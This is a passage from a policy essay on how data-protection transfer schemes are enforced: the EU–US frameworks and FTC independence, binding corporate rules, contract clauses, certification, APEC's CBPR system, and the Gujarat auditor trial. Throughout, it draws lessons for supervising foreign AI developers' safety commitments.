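| Data Privacy Framework (since 2023) | Over 2,800 in July 2024; over 3,700 in November 2026 | No decisions by October 2024 |

The oldest cases on the list date from 2009, so Safe Harbor seems to have gone almost nine years without a case. Enforcement picked up late in the scheme's life, and 29 of the 39 cases came after a 2012 settlement with Myspace. The defendants included three American football teams and a bagel manufacturer. Even if all 29 concerned false claims of membership, they would equal only about 7% of the 427 false claimants that Connolly counted in 2013.

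The FTC has not published exactly how many of its cases involved false claims of membership and how many involved breaches of the principles themselves. In its 2023 letter, it said that many of the companies had let their certification lapse and others had never completed it. Five settlements in September 2019 followed this pattern. Four of the companies had applied but not finished, and the fifth had ignored the Commerce Department's warnings that its certification had lapsed, according to PubKGroup's *FTC Settles Enforcement Actions Relating to Privacy Shield Certifications* (2019). The fifth had also failed to complete its annual verification or meet its duties towards data it already held.

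The FTC picked out three cases as models of substantive enforcement. Flo, a fertility-tracking app, had disclosed users' health information to analytics companies after promising to keep it private. CafePress had failed to secure customers' data and covered up a major breach. Twitter had used data it collected for account security to sell targeted advertising. In each case the FTC alleged violations of Privacy Shield alongside other misconduct. The FTC routinely checks for such violations when it investigates a company's privacy practices, so a company's certification gives the FTC an additional charge to bring.

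Only a small minority of the 65 cases appear to be substantive, probably because such cases take more work. One official with a browser can find dozens of lapsed certifications, whereas the Flo case required evidence about where an app sent its data. A supervisor of AI developers would be similarly tempted to pursue missing documents rather than examine the quality of safety tests.

A first case normally ends in an order rather than a fine. In 2019, for example, four companies that had never finished certifying had to stop misrepresenting their membership and report to the FTC. Breaking an order can bring severe penalties, up to $50,120 per violation, or per day for a continuing violation, at the 2023 rate. Twitter paid $150 million for violating an earlier order through practices that affected more than 140 million customers.

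The FTC kept enforcing companies' Privacy Shield promises after the Court of Justice struck down the scheme in July 2020, because a company that still claimed to follow the principles could mislead people by breaking them.

In 2023 the FTC promised to concentrate on substantive violations under the new Framework and leave most questions of membership to the Commerce Department. By the European Commission's review of October 2024, the FTC was investigating several certified companies but had issued no decisions. The Commerce Department had looked for violations mainly through ad hoc searches of websites and social media. It had found none and had referred no companies to the FTC. The European panel had received no complaints, and nobody had asked for arbitration. BBB National Programs, a private dispute service, received 87 complaints from Europeans. Only two were eligible, and it closed both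 because the complainants stopped replying.

These figures could mean that companies were behaving well, but the Commission suspected that people might not know their rights and told the Department to step up its checks. An employee in Milan may never learn that an American payroll company holds her data, let alone that it has misused it. Users of an AI model would be no more likely to notice that its developer had skipped a safety test.

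### Why the Court of Justice struck down the first two schemes

The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's approvals of Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield after challenges by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. In both cases the main problem was surveillance by the American state, not poor compliance by companies.

In *Schrems I*, the 2015 judgment on Safe Harbor, the Court objected to American law that gave public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications, as Jacobson, Kiosse and colleagues recount in a history of the schemes. Privacy Shield then imposed stricter rules on passing data to third parties and added arbitration and a way for Europeans to seek redress. The American authorities also promised to monitor companies more actively. In *Schrems II*, in 2020, the Court found that Europeans still lacked adequate judicial remedies and protection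 against surveillance.

The FTC and its critics agree on this reading. The FTC's 2023 letter attributes the loss of Privacy Shield to issues other than the commercial principles the FTC enforced. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), by Schrems's organisation noyb, attributes the end of both schemes to American surveillance laws and the lack of remedies in American courts.

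The payroll company in the example could have kept every promise it made and the result would have been the same, because it had to comply with an intelligence agency's lawful demand for the data, and the principles allowed for this. The current version, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles*, still permits a company to limit its adherence where national security requires. Connolly found in 2013 that only 1–2% of Safe Harbor members mentioned the exception in their public policies.

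A company can promise only what its government leaves it free to do. Better FTC enforcement could not have fixed this, so the United States had to change its own rules. President Biden issued an executive order that created the Data Protection Review Court, an executive-branch body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance, and the Commission approved the present Framework on that basis. Any scheme for AI developers would have the same weakness if a government could order a developer to set aside its safety commitments.

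Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul that approval. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected his case in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). His appeal to the higher Court of Justice was pending in November 2026.

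### Whether the FTC is still an independent supervisor

The newest threat to the Framework is the FTC's loss of independence from the president. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks*. The FTC's statute allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, holding that the FTC exercises executive power and that the president must therefore control it, including by removing commissioners at will.

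The ruling matters in Europe because the EU's treaties require an independent authority to oversee data protection. A country that wants data to flow freely from the EU must offer essentially equivalent protection, and the GDPR lists an effective independent supervisor among the factors the Commission must consider. The Commission relied on the FTC to meet this requirement, and its decision approving the Framework describes the commissioners' protection from removal in detail. The decision relies on the independent FTC 259 times, by noyb's count. Schrems called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way because he believes the United States no longer has any independent authorities.

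Others were more cautious. In a letter to the responsible commissioner on 9 July, the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a group of American and European consumer organisations, asked the Commission to revoke the decision if it found American oversight insufficiently independent (TACD, 2026). Talus, the chair of the European Data Protection Board, wrote to the same commissioner on 31 July (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). She pointed out that the Commission had expressly relied on the removal protection and asked it to assess closely whether the ruling affected the Framework, but she did not ask it to suspend the Framework.

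Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported that EU and US officials defended the scheme at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who directs the Framework at the Commerce Department, saw no practical effect. He argued that the FTC could still police companies' commitments and was still obliged to enforce the FTC Act. He added that few disputes reach the FTC, because they go first to the company, the complaints body and the arbitrators. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that its assessment was continuing. She stressed that the ruling chiefly concerned the commercial side of the Framework rather than government access to data, and that other institutions enforce contract clauses and binding corporate rules (approved rules for data within a corporate group).

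A law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026) supports part of this defence. The ruling changes the president's relationship with the FTC but not the laws the FTC enforces, and state attorneys general keep their independent powers over privacy and consumer protection. The lawyers expect FTC policy to follow presidential priorities more closely, including in its choice of cases and settlements. BBB National Programs' *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that a fresh assessment could give the Framework a firmer evidential basis. BBB provides one of the Framework's dispute services, so it has an interest in the Framework's survival.

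Greenstein's argument does not answer the critics' main objection. They accept that the FTC still has its powers, but a president can now dismiss commissioners for using them against a company he favours, or for refusing to use them. Klingvall's distinction is also less reassuring than it sounds, because *Slaughter* weakens the FTC's part of the scheme, which the Court of Justice had left largely alone when it objected to surveillance in the two earlier cases. The critics have the stronger case on the wording of European law.

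The officials' argument is stronger on practice. Nobody in this dispute has identified a Framework case that the FTC dropped on a president's instructions. Nor had independence made the FTC an energetic enforcer, since its commissioners had full protection from removal throughout the years when it brought no Safe Harbor cases. A supervisor needs staff, evidence and a willingness to act, as well as protection from political interference. A European authority that wanted the FTC to enforce OpenAI's safety commitments would have to worry about all of these, and about the president's view of OpenAI.

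The pending appeal may not resolve the question. The General Court judged Latombe's case on the facts of 2023 (Verfassungsblog, 2026), when the commissioners still had their protection. The lawyers on Mondaq expect the Court of Justice to rule in the first half of 2027 and see a reasonable possibility that it will strike the Framework down. Schrems was drafting a separate challenge based on *Slaughter* but had not lodged it by November 2026. A case that began in 2026 would probably not reach the Court of Justice until 2029 or 2030. Until a court or the Commission acts, the Framework remains valid and its members can keep receiving data. Many companies also sign standard contractual clauses as a precaution.

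## Binding corporate rules and contract clauses

Under the Data Privacy Framework, a European authority has to rely on an American one to punish an American company. Binding corporate rules and standard contractual clauses, two of the GDPR's other transfer instruments, leave enforcement to European authorities. Under both, a company abroad promises to protect the data it receives, and a company in the EU must take responsibility for that promise or stop sending the data.

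Suppose the manufacturer in Milan moves its payroll work from outside companies to its own subsidiary in Pune, India. It could sign standard clauses with the subsidiary or adopt binding corporate rules, a data protection policy that applies throughout a corporate group. Franchises and joint ventures can also use such rules, according to Arthur Cox's *New BCR co-operation procedure for supervisory authorities* (2025), but an unrelated payroll company cannot.

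### How an internal policy becomes enforceable

Under Article 47 of the GDPR, a company can rely on its own privacy policy to transfer data out of the EU only if the policy meets a list of requirements and a data protection authority has approved it. According to the European Commission, the policy must include all the general data protection principles and give individuals enforceable rights.

The Milan group would draft its rules and propose a lead authority to review them. The EDPB (2025) pays particular attention to where the group has its European headquarters, so the lead would probably be Italy's Garante. The other national authorities have two weeks to object to that choice, or four if one of them asks for more time. The Garante goes through the draft with the group, then sends it for a second review to one or two other authorities, usually two if the group sends data abroad from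 fourteen or more member states. Every authority then has a month to comment on a consolidated draft, and any that does not reply counts as agreeing.

The Garante next submits a draft decision to the EDPB, which gives an opinion. The opinion is not binding, but if the Garante refused to follow it, another authority or the Commission could ask the EDPB for a binding decision. Once the Garante approves the rules, the group can use them in every member state without further permission.

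The rules must also bind the group's own companies, including the one in Pune. The companies can sign an agreement with one another, or the group can make a unilateral declaration if the law of the relevant member state treats such declarations as binding. Bird & Bird's *Latest updates to EU BCRs* (2022), which reproduces the EDPB's draft guidance, adds that the rules must bind employees and give rights to the people whose data the group holds. These people, such as an employee in Milan, are called third-party beneficiaries because they can enforce an agreement they did not sign.

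A group must tell the authorities about changes to its approved rules, and the authorities can later raise the standard those rules must meet. When the EDPB drafted new requirements in 2022, it expected already approved groups to update their rules to match, according to JD Supra's *EDPB adopts draft recommendations*.

### A breach in Pune and a remedy in Milan

Suppose the subsidiary in Pune leaves employees' bank details on an unprotected server, and a fraudster uses them to steal €3,000 from an employee in Milan. The employee could try to sue the subsidiary, but she would need help from the Indian courts to collect any money.

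Article 47 gives her an easier route. The group's rules must allow her to complain to a data protection authority, to go to court in a member state and, where appropriate, to receive compensation. A group company in the EU, here the manufacturer in Milan, must also accept liability for breaches by members outside the EU. The article, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts the company "only if it proves that that member is not responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

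The employee sues the manufacturer in an Italian court. She has to show that she lost the money and that a breach of the rules was the likely cause. The manufacturer then has to prove that the subsidiary was not responsible, perhaps with server records showing that nobody outside the company opened the file. If it cannot, the court orders it to pay, and the bailiff can collect the money in Milan. The Garante can also order the manufacturer to stop sending data to Pune, and none of this requires action by an Indian court or official.

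The manufacturer is a liable local party with assets, so the employee can collect the money from it. The reversed burden of proof helps her because she cannot inspect a server in Pune, while the manufacturer can demand the records from its own subsidiary. If the records do not exist, the manufacturer loses, so it has a reason to audit the subsidiary before anything goes wrong.

Both devices would be useful against a foreign AI developer. An outsider can rarely show that a developer skipped a safety test, but a local company that had to prove the test took place would need to obtain the results. The employee's claim depends on a loss of €3,000, however, so a rule for AI would have to make the local company liable for a missing test even if no loss resulted.

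A group headquartered outside Europe, such as an American one, can use binding corporate rules if it delegates responsibility to a member based in the EU and that member accepts liability. A court can collect only what that member owns, so applicants must confirm that it could pay compensation. Britain's version of the law, *Article 47 Binding corporate rules*, keeps this arrangement but requires the liable company to be established in the United Kingdom.

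Few people would go to court over €3,000. Datenschutz notizen's *Update of the application for approval and guiding principles* says corporate groups must therefore accept that a non-profit body may represent the individuals concerned. The same arrangement could suit AI safety, where watchdog organisations are more likely than ordinary users to notice a broken commitment.

### Contract clauses and the duty to suspend

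If the manufacturer goes back to the outside payroll company in India, it will need standard contractual clauses. The European Commission wrote these clauses, and the two companies can sign them without any authority's approval.

The current clauses, which date from 2021, require the payroll company to warn the manufacturer if it can no longer comply. The manufacturer must then suspend the transfers until the problem is solved or the contract ends, and it may terminate the contract if the payroll company is still not complying after a month. Because the payroll company handles the data on the manufacturer's behalf, the manufacturer is also liable to employees for damage the payroll company causes. The clauses therefore also make a local party liable, although the manufacturer and the payroll company are separate businesses.

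This duty makes the manufacturer, as exporter, the first enforcer, and the Garante needs to step in only if the manufacturer fails to act. But the manufacturer relies on the supplier to run its payroll every month, so it may prefer not to ask difficult questions. It also has less access to the supplier's records than to its own subsidiary's.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission used this kind of power in May 2023, when it fined Meta's Irish subsidiary €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States that it made under standard clauses. The Commission could act against a company in Dublin without enforcing anything in California. But the case was about American surveillance law, so it does not show how well a supervisor can detect a recipient that breaks its own promises.

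### Moerel's case for corporate rules

In *Binding Corporate Rules*, Lokke Moerel (2011) argues that a company's own rules can protect people better than contracts or national laws do. Moerel, a Dutch lawyer who helped develop the instrument, traces her interest in it to a failure with contract clauses.

In 1999 a large American bank began to hold the data of its employees and customers around the world in one system in the United States. Moerel worked for the law firm that had to make the transfers from Europe lawful. This meant a contract between each European company in the group and each company that received data in a country without adequate protection, as well as permits from national authorities. A group with fifteen companies in Europe and twenty outside could need 300 contracts on this model. (The 2021 clauses allow several companies to join a single contract.)

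After four years the lawyers had still not met all the formal requirements. Some authorities never issued their permits, and some never replied. Meanwhile, the bank had changed its systems so much that the contracts were out of date. Moerel thought the exercise had given employees and customers no real protection, because outside lawyers had done all the work without involving the bank. The contracts gave people rights, but nobody had to publish the contracts, so few people were likely to learn of their rights.

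During the same years, other multinationals asked Moerel's firm to review their global privacy policies. The reviews cost a fraction as much in legal fees and changed how the companies handled data. Complaints rose after companies introduced internal procedures for handling them. Moerel took this as a good sign, since people had probably not been pursuing their complaints before.

In April 2003 she proposed in a Dutch newspaper that an internal code could replace the contracts. The head of the Dutch data protection authority invited her firm and five of its clients, including Philips, Shell and Heineken, to discuss the idea. The EU's data protection authorities published their first joint opinion on such codes that June.

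Moerel calls the result transnational private regulation, meaning rules written by private organisations that apply across borders. She starts from the problem that territorial law is hard to enforce abroad, which cooperation between authorities cannot solve where the other country has no adequate law. But a multinational can apply one standard everywhere it operates, including in countries with no data protection law. It has a commercial reason to do so, because one standard and one lead authority are easier to deal with than dozens.

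The individual would have a single place to complain. The employee in Milan could write in Italian to her employer, whichever part of the group was at fault. Her employer would have the complaint translated and pass it through the group's procedure. If she was still dissatisfied, it would help her take the matter to the lead authority or the courts in that authority's country.

Moerel did not claim that binding corporate rules already achieved all this in 2011. Some authorities still refused to recognise them or added their own requirements. Her conclusion about enforcement also assumed that a group could validly choose which country's law and courts would apply, and that individuals could enforce the group's unilateral promises. She recommended that the EU write binding corporate rules into legislation, preferably a regulation, which the GDPR later did.

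The GDPR did not adopt her proposal that companies report on their compliance in a comparable format in their annual reports. In support of the proposal, she argues from game theory that a company dealing with a long series of customers has a reason to keep its promises only if later customers can find out how it treated earlier ones. Most AI developers publish their promises more readily than evidence of keeping them, so the argument applies to them too.

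Her account of the bank is strong evidence that a company can spend years on contracts without protecting anyone. Her evidence that corporate policies work better is weaker, because it comes from her experience advising the companies that used them, before the formal scheme existed. Those companies had asked for a review, which suggests they took privacy more seriously than most.

### Approvals, time and enforcement

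The EDPB's register of approved rules, *Binding Corporate Rules*, had 253 entries in late October 2026, a small fraction of the Data Privacy Framework's membership. Fewer than 253 groups have approved rules, because the register lists the rules for a group's own data separately from those for data it handles for clients. Accenture, for example, appears twice. The register also includes approvals from before the GDPR, which remain valid.

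Regulators approve new binding corporate rules slowly. The EDPB (2026) reports that it issued 29 opinions in 2025 on binding corporate rules and national certification criteria, and at most 25 of them concerned corporate rules.

The Wikipedia article *Binding corporate rules* gives six to nine months as the usual approval time, but it describes the procedure before the GDPR and leaves out the group's own preparation. Moerel found that putting the rules into practice usually took at least two years, because nearly every part of the business had to be involved. The current procedure has no fixed end date, and Arthur Cox notes that the lead authority and the second reviewers may send a draft back to the group as many times as they like. Reliable figures for the total cost are hard to find. Much of it must be staff time, and the group also has to translate the final rules into the language of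 the authority in each country it sends data from.

There is much less public information about enforcement. The register links to the decisions that approved rules under the GDPR, but it does not record complaints, breaches or penalties, so it cannot show whether anyone has obtained a remedy like the one in the Milan example or whether any group has lost its approval. The number of approvals shows that some multinationals find the rules worth having, but it is not evidence that they follow them.

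At one time, companies seem to have run little risk by ignoring the transfer rules altogether. Moerel cites a 2003 report in which the European Commission complained that national authorities had notified it of a "derisory" number of authorised transfers. The Commission suspected that many companies were sending data abroad without authorisation. Companies that spent years obtaining approval could therefore be competing with others that had not sought it.

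### Large groups and local law

Critics object that binding corporate rules suit only large groups. A small firm has no use for a policy that covers forty subsidiaries and cannot spare two years to introduce one. This objection matters less for AI safety, because the developers of the most capable models are mostly large or well funded.

The need for a company in the EU is a more serious obstacle. Article 47 works because the group already has a European member with assets or business at risk. DeepSeek has no European subsidiary to name as the liable party. It could set one up, but that would expose it to penalties it can now avoid, so it would want something in return.

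Foreign law can also override the rules, as it can override a company's promises under the Data Privacy Framework. Since *Schrems II*, exporters have had to check whether the law of the receiving country would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises. If it would, and they cannot add enough protection to compensate, they may not send the data. CIPL (2023), a think tank funded by a law firm and 90 companies, considered the EDPB's draft guidance on this point too strict because it ignored the circumstances of the transfer and past experience in the country concerned.

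The dispute over the FTC's independence has revived this objection. According to a July 2026 briefing on Mondaq, Schrems argues that corporate rules and standard clauses for transfers to the United States may also be flawed, because companies assumed the FTC was independent when they assessed American law. The Garante can still act against the manufacturer in Milan, whoever controls the FTC. But it cannot protect data that an American agency has already lawfully obtained, so its only real remedy is to stop further transfers.

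## Certification bodies and monitored codes of conduct

Under contract clauses, the manufacturer in Milan has to rely on its Indian payroll company's own account of much of what happens in India. Two more GDPR transfer instruments, certification and codes of conduct, add a private checker. A certification body is an outside organisation that checks a firm against a standard and issues a certificate. A monitoring body does similar work for firms that have joined an industry's code of conduct.

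A private checker can often inspect offices abroad that a supervisor cannot, because it normally needs only the company's consent. It also does work that the supervisor would otherwise have to staff and pay for. But the company usually chooses and pays the checker, giving it a reason to be lenient.

### How a foreign firm gets a GDPR certificate

An organisation called a scheme owner usually writes the criteria, although a data protection authority or a certification body may do so too. A national authority approves them after an opinion from the EDPB, or the EDPB approves them as a Europe-wide seal.

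The only approved scheme for transfers is an extension of the Europrivacy certificate. The European Centre for Certification and Privacy wrote its criteria, Luxembourg's authority submitted them in January 2026, and the EDPB approved them that April in *Opinion 15/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026).

Under the GDPR, a certification body must itself be accredited by the national accreditation body, the data protection authority or both, according to the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Comparative analysis of core elements of GDPR certification* (2024). The accreditation body applies an international standard for certifiers and the authority's extra requirements. The certification body must inform the authority before it issues a certificate, and the authority can order it to refuse or withdraw one.

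If the Indian payroll company applies for the Europrivacy transfer certificate, it must first show that Indian law and practice would not prevent it from meeting the criteria. If it cannot, the process stops before the audit. If it can, an auditor examines areas such as security, the handling of data breaches and any further transfers to other companies. The payroll company must also appoint a data protection officer, even where the GDPR would not require one.

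No Italian employee's data may reach India before the company has its certificate, so the auditor may have to test the systems with other data or invented records. The auditor repeats those tests at the next regular audit, once real data are being transferred. Stalla-Bourdillon explains that certifiers typically carry out lighter audits every year or so between full ones. *Article 42 Certification* limits a certificate to three years and requires the certifier or the authority to withdraw it if the company stops meeting the requirements.

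The EDPB approved the Europrivacy criteria but not the methods auditors use to test compliance with them, so a certificate's reliability depends largely on the certification body and whoever accredited it. A certificate covers particular uses of data rather than a whole company, so the manufacturer has to check that the payroll company's certificate includes the service it is buying.

### Why the firm must also sign a contract

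A certificate records the certifier's judgement but does not by itself give an employee in Milan a claim against a company in India. Nor does the GDPR directly bind an Indian company that only receives data from a European business. The GDPR therefore requires the certified foreign company to make "binding and enforceable commitments" as well, usually in a contract with the business that sends the data.

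Under the Europrivacy criteria, the payroll company must promise the manufacturer, among other things, to:

- let employees enforce the certification rules against it as third-party beneficiaries
- cooperate with the Garante, accept its audits and inspections, and abide by its decisions
- obey binding decisions of European courts about the certification
- process the data only while its certificate is valid, and return or delete them if it loses the certificate

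These promises provide a legal basis for a claim, which the certificate does not. An employee could sue in an Italian court. She may also be able to claim from the manufacturer, because the G7 authorities describe the commitments as enforceable against the exporter.

Collecting money from the payroll company or sending officials to inspect it could still require help from India. Withdrawing the certificate would not, and the company would then lose the work unless it found another lawful basis for receiving the data.

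The transfer certificate would not help with DeepSeek, because it is open only to importers outside the GDPR's direct reach, and the GDPR applies directly to DeepSeek. DeepSeek could apply for the ordinary Europrivacy certificate, whose latest version covers foreign firms that offer services to people in Europe. But it already collects users' data without one, so it would gain little beyond a better reputation.

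### Codes of conduct and their monitors

An industry association usually writes a code of conduct, and a data protection authority approves it. For a code to serve as a transfer instrument, the European Commission must also recognise it as valid throughout the EU, as National Law Review explains. A foreign firm that joins such a code must sign binding commitments, as it does for certification.

The GDPR requires a code's monitoring body to show the authority that it is independent and has no conflict of interest, but monitors differ in how closely they are tied to the industry. According to the EDPB's official register, *Codes of conduct*, three outside firms and laboratories monitor the code for cloud infrastructure providers. The company Scope Europe both owns and monitors the EU Cloud Code of Conduct. An internal committee monitors the code for clinical research companies.

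The register has 39 entries, but some only set out requirements for monitoring bodies, and one German code appears twice. CNIL's *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026), a map by the French data protection authority, shows 21 codes as of April 2026, for fields such as notarial work, credit reporting and temporary employment. No code on the map or in the register seems to be a transfer code. The EU Cloud Code's organisers have drafted a transfer module and consulted the public on it, but in January 2026 they were still finalising the text before submitting it to the supervisory authority (EU Cloud CoC's *Advancing Cross-Border Compliance*).

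Certification has not spread much further. The EDPB's register of schemes, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, had grown to 17 entries by August 2026, including accreditation requirements. At least ten were sets of certification criteria, and only the Europrivacy extension was for transfers. The register does not show how many companies use the schemes. Few companies can have obtained the transfer certificate, because the EDPB approved it only in April and certifiers may first need changes to their accreditation.

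The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and took almost eight years to produce one certification scheme for transfers. This is probably because standard contractual clauses are free and need no approval, so most exporters have little to gain from an audit. According to the EU Cloud CoC (2026), whose organisers naturally favour wider use, a 2026 conference panel that included the EDPB's chair discussed codes and certification as useful but underused tools. Newman (2026) reports in *EU GDPR codes of conduct better option for global data transfers* that an official at Norway's data protection authority also called for more centralised work on codes.

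### The Cross-Border Privacy Rules

In 2011, governments around the Pacific set up a larger certification system through Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum for trade and economic policy. The system, called the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), has 50 requirements based on nine privacy principles. Its certification bodies are called accountability agents.

Suppose a hotel group in Singapore wants to send guests' details to a marketing company in Japan. Singapore's law accepts a CBPR certificate as a basis for the transfer. To get one, the marketing company fills in a questionnaire about its practices and sends it, with supporting documents, to an accountability agent in Japan. The agent checks the answers and helps the company make any changes needed to pass. Once certified, the company appears in a public directory and must renew its certification every year.

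If a guest complains that the marketing company has misused her details and the company does not resolve the complaint, the agent must offer to settle the dispute. If the company has broken the rules, the agent sets a deadline to fix the breach and can impose a penalty if the company misses it. If the breach also seems to violate Japanese law, the agent refers the case to a public authority. Every participating government must have an authority that can enforce the requirements under domestic law against both certified companies and accountability agents. In the United States, this authority is the FTC, which can treat a broken CBPR promise as deception.

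The members must approve each accountability agent unanimously. An agent must apply for renewed recognition after its first year and every two years after that. It also reports complaint statistics annually.

Several governments founded a separate forum in 2022 to take the system beyond APEC. The global version opened on 2 June 2025 and automatically recognised existing APEC certificates, according to Inside Privacy (2025). The forum has nine full members: Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Britain, Bermuda, Mauritius and Dubai's financial centre are associates, so they can join discussions but cannot offer the certificate to their own companies. Bermuda and the Dubai centre nonetheless accept the certificate as a basis for transfers, as do Japan and Singapore.

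Few companies have joined APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system. In 2024, thirteen years after it began, the G7 authorities counted eight accountability agents and just over 70 certified companies. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework attracted far more companies in its first year, probably because it requires no outside audit and gives access to the whole European market. A CBPR certificate, by contrast, has legal effect for data transfers in only a few jurisdictions.

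### How the two kinds of certification compare

Data protection authorities from the G7 countries compared the CBPR system with GDPR certification in October 2024. No GDPR transfer scheme existed yet, so they worked from the EDPB's guidelines. Their document does not rank the two systems or state any participating authority's official position.

| | GDPR certification for transfers | Cross-Border Privacy Rules |
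|---|---|---|
| Who approves the criteria | The EDPB or a national authority | The member governments together |
| Who checks the firm | An accredited certification body, or in some countries the authority | An accountability agent approved by all members |
| How long a certificate lasts | Up to three years | One year |
| Which authority can act against the firm | The authority in the exporter's country | An authority in the certified firm's own country |
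| Whether an injured person can sue | Yes, in a European court | Depends on the member's law |
| Whether anyone must assess the law where the firm is based | Yes | No |
| What the firm does if a government demands data | Informs the exporter and challenges unlawful demands | Follows its own procedure for responding |

The choice of authority matters most for foreign AI developers. GDPR certification uses a contract to make the foreign firm answer to the exporter's supervisor. The CBPR system, like the Data Privacy Framework, relies on the firm's own government, and it accepts only governments that can show they are able to enforce the rules. Neither India nor China is a member, so neither the payroll company nor DeepSeek could obtain a certificate at home. The system works best between countries that already trust one another's regulators.

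### Government backing and weak standards

Supporters and critics of the CBPR system disagree about whether it is more than self-regulation. CIPL, an industry-funded think tank, insists in *Mapping Updated Global CBPR and Global PRP Systems' Program Requirements* (2026) that the rules are "not self-regulatory best practices" but government-recognised programmes that public authorities can enforce. It also finds that 72% of the requirements fully match provisions of the GDPR and encourages the EU to discuss taking part.

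Critics have long objected to the standard itself. Stalla-Bourdillon cites the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, who described APEC's privacy framework as a new low standard for the region and in 2022 asked whether the global version was a recipe for failure. She also cites a comparison by Sullivan, who found the framework lacked the necessary clarity and detail and generally fell short of the GDPR.

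CIPL is right that governments back the system, since they approve the agents and membership depends on having an authority that can enforce the requirements. But this does not answer the critics' point about how much the requirements demand. CIPL's 72% is weak evidence on that because it measures how much of the CBPR standard appears in the GDPR. A very short standard could score 100% and still omit most of what European law requires. CIPL also made the reverse comparison and found gaps, including automated decisions and people's right to move their data to another service.

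The forum narrowed some of the other gaps in March 2026, when it added requirements on sensitive information, children's data, risk assessments and breach notification. The G7 authorities had found in 2024 that the system did not require companies to notify regulators or individuals of a breach.

There is little public record of enforcement. In 2016 and 2017 the FTC settled with four companies that had falsely claimed to take part in the APEC system. Accountability agents are supposed to check whether certified companies follow the rules, but these cases, like most of the FTC's Safe Harbor cases, provide little evidence of whether they do.

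### When the firm pays its checker

An accountability agent that refuses a certificate risks losing a customer. If the marketing company in the example thinks its agent is too strict, it can look for another approved one. A lenient agent keeps its clients and saves money by doing less work. The people harmed by a poor check, such as the hotel's guests, do not choose the agent and will rarely find out what it did. An agent's reputation offers some protection, but only if its mistakes become public.

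The FTC's 2014 case against TRUSTe shows that a certification body can neglect its work for years before anyone acts. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that companies displayed on their websites, including seals for members of Safe Harbor, and told the public that it recertified every company each year. According to the FTC's complaint, it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also become a for-profit company in 2008 but let some clients keep describing it as a non-profit.

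The FTC treated both matters as deception, because people who saw a seal had reason to believe TRUSTe had done the annual check. TRUSTe agreed to stop making such misrepresentations and to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each review it missed. The settlement does not show that the unchecked companies had mishandled data, since nobody established what the missing reviews would have found.

The case against TRUSTe rested on its own promise, separate from any promise by the companies it certified. A supervisor could use the same method against an auditor that falsely claimed to have tested an AI model. But the earliest missed reviews were about eight years old by the time of the settlement, and a skipped review is much easier to prove than a bad one. TRUSTe, which now trades as TrustArc, became the first CBPR accountability agent in 2013 and kept that role after the settlement.

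### The Gujarat audit trial

The best evidence on whether different incentives would make checkers more honest comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's environmental regulator. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

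They worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, continued under the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund instead of letting the plants pay.
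3. They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually within a few weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to those of the independent staff.

The ordinary system had produced largely false reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in a plant's smoke, whereas the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that honest measurement would be unlikely to produce.

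Under the new arrangements, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with a limit. They also reported pollution levels 50–70% higher than those reported under the ordinary system. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. They therefore knew how to take accurate readings but lacked a reason to report them under the ordinary system.

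The plants then cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured, relative to plants in the ordinary system. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most. Gujarat's regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

This is much stronger evidence than the TRUSTe case because the researchers chose at random which plants came under the new rules. But they introduced the changes together, so it is unclear from the trial how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or repeating their measurements. The auditors also had a clear quantity to measure and a legal limit for it. AI auditors often have neither, and a second team may find their results harder to reproduce.

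### Which features cross-border schemes have adopted

The trial suggests that an auditor reports more honestly when the audited firm cannot choose or pay it and when someone repeats part of its work. The reports also need to reach a regulator that will act on them. Accreditation alone was not enough in Gujarat, where the auditors who filed false reports held licences from the regulator.

GDPR certification and the CBPR system both control who may become a checker, but the firm still chooses and pays its own. Neither system assigns checkers at random or pays them from a common fund. Annual recertification under the CBPR system does not remove the conflict of interest, because the accountability agent earns another fee each year if it keeps the client. The agent also helps applicants to pass, which may strengthen its interest in approving them.

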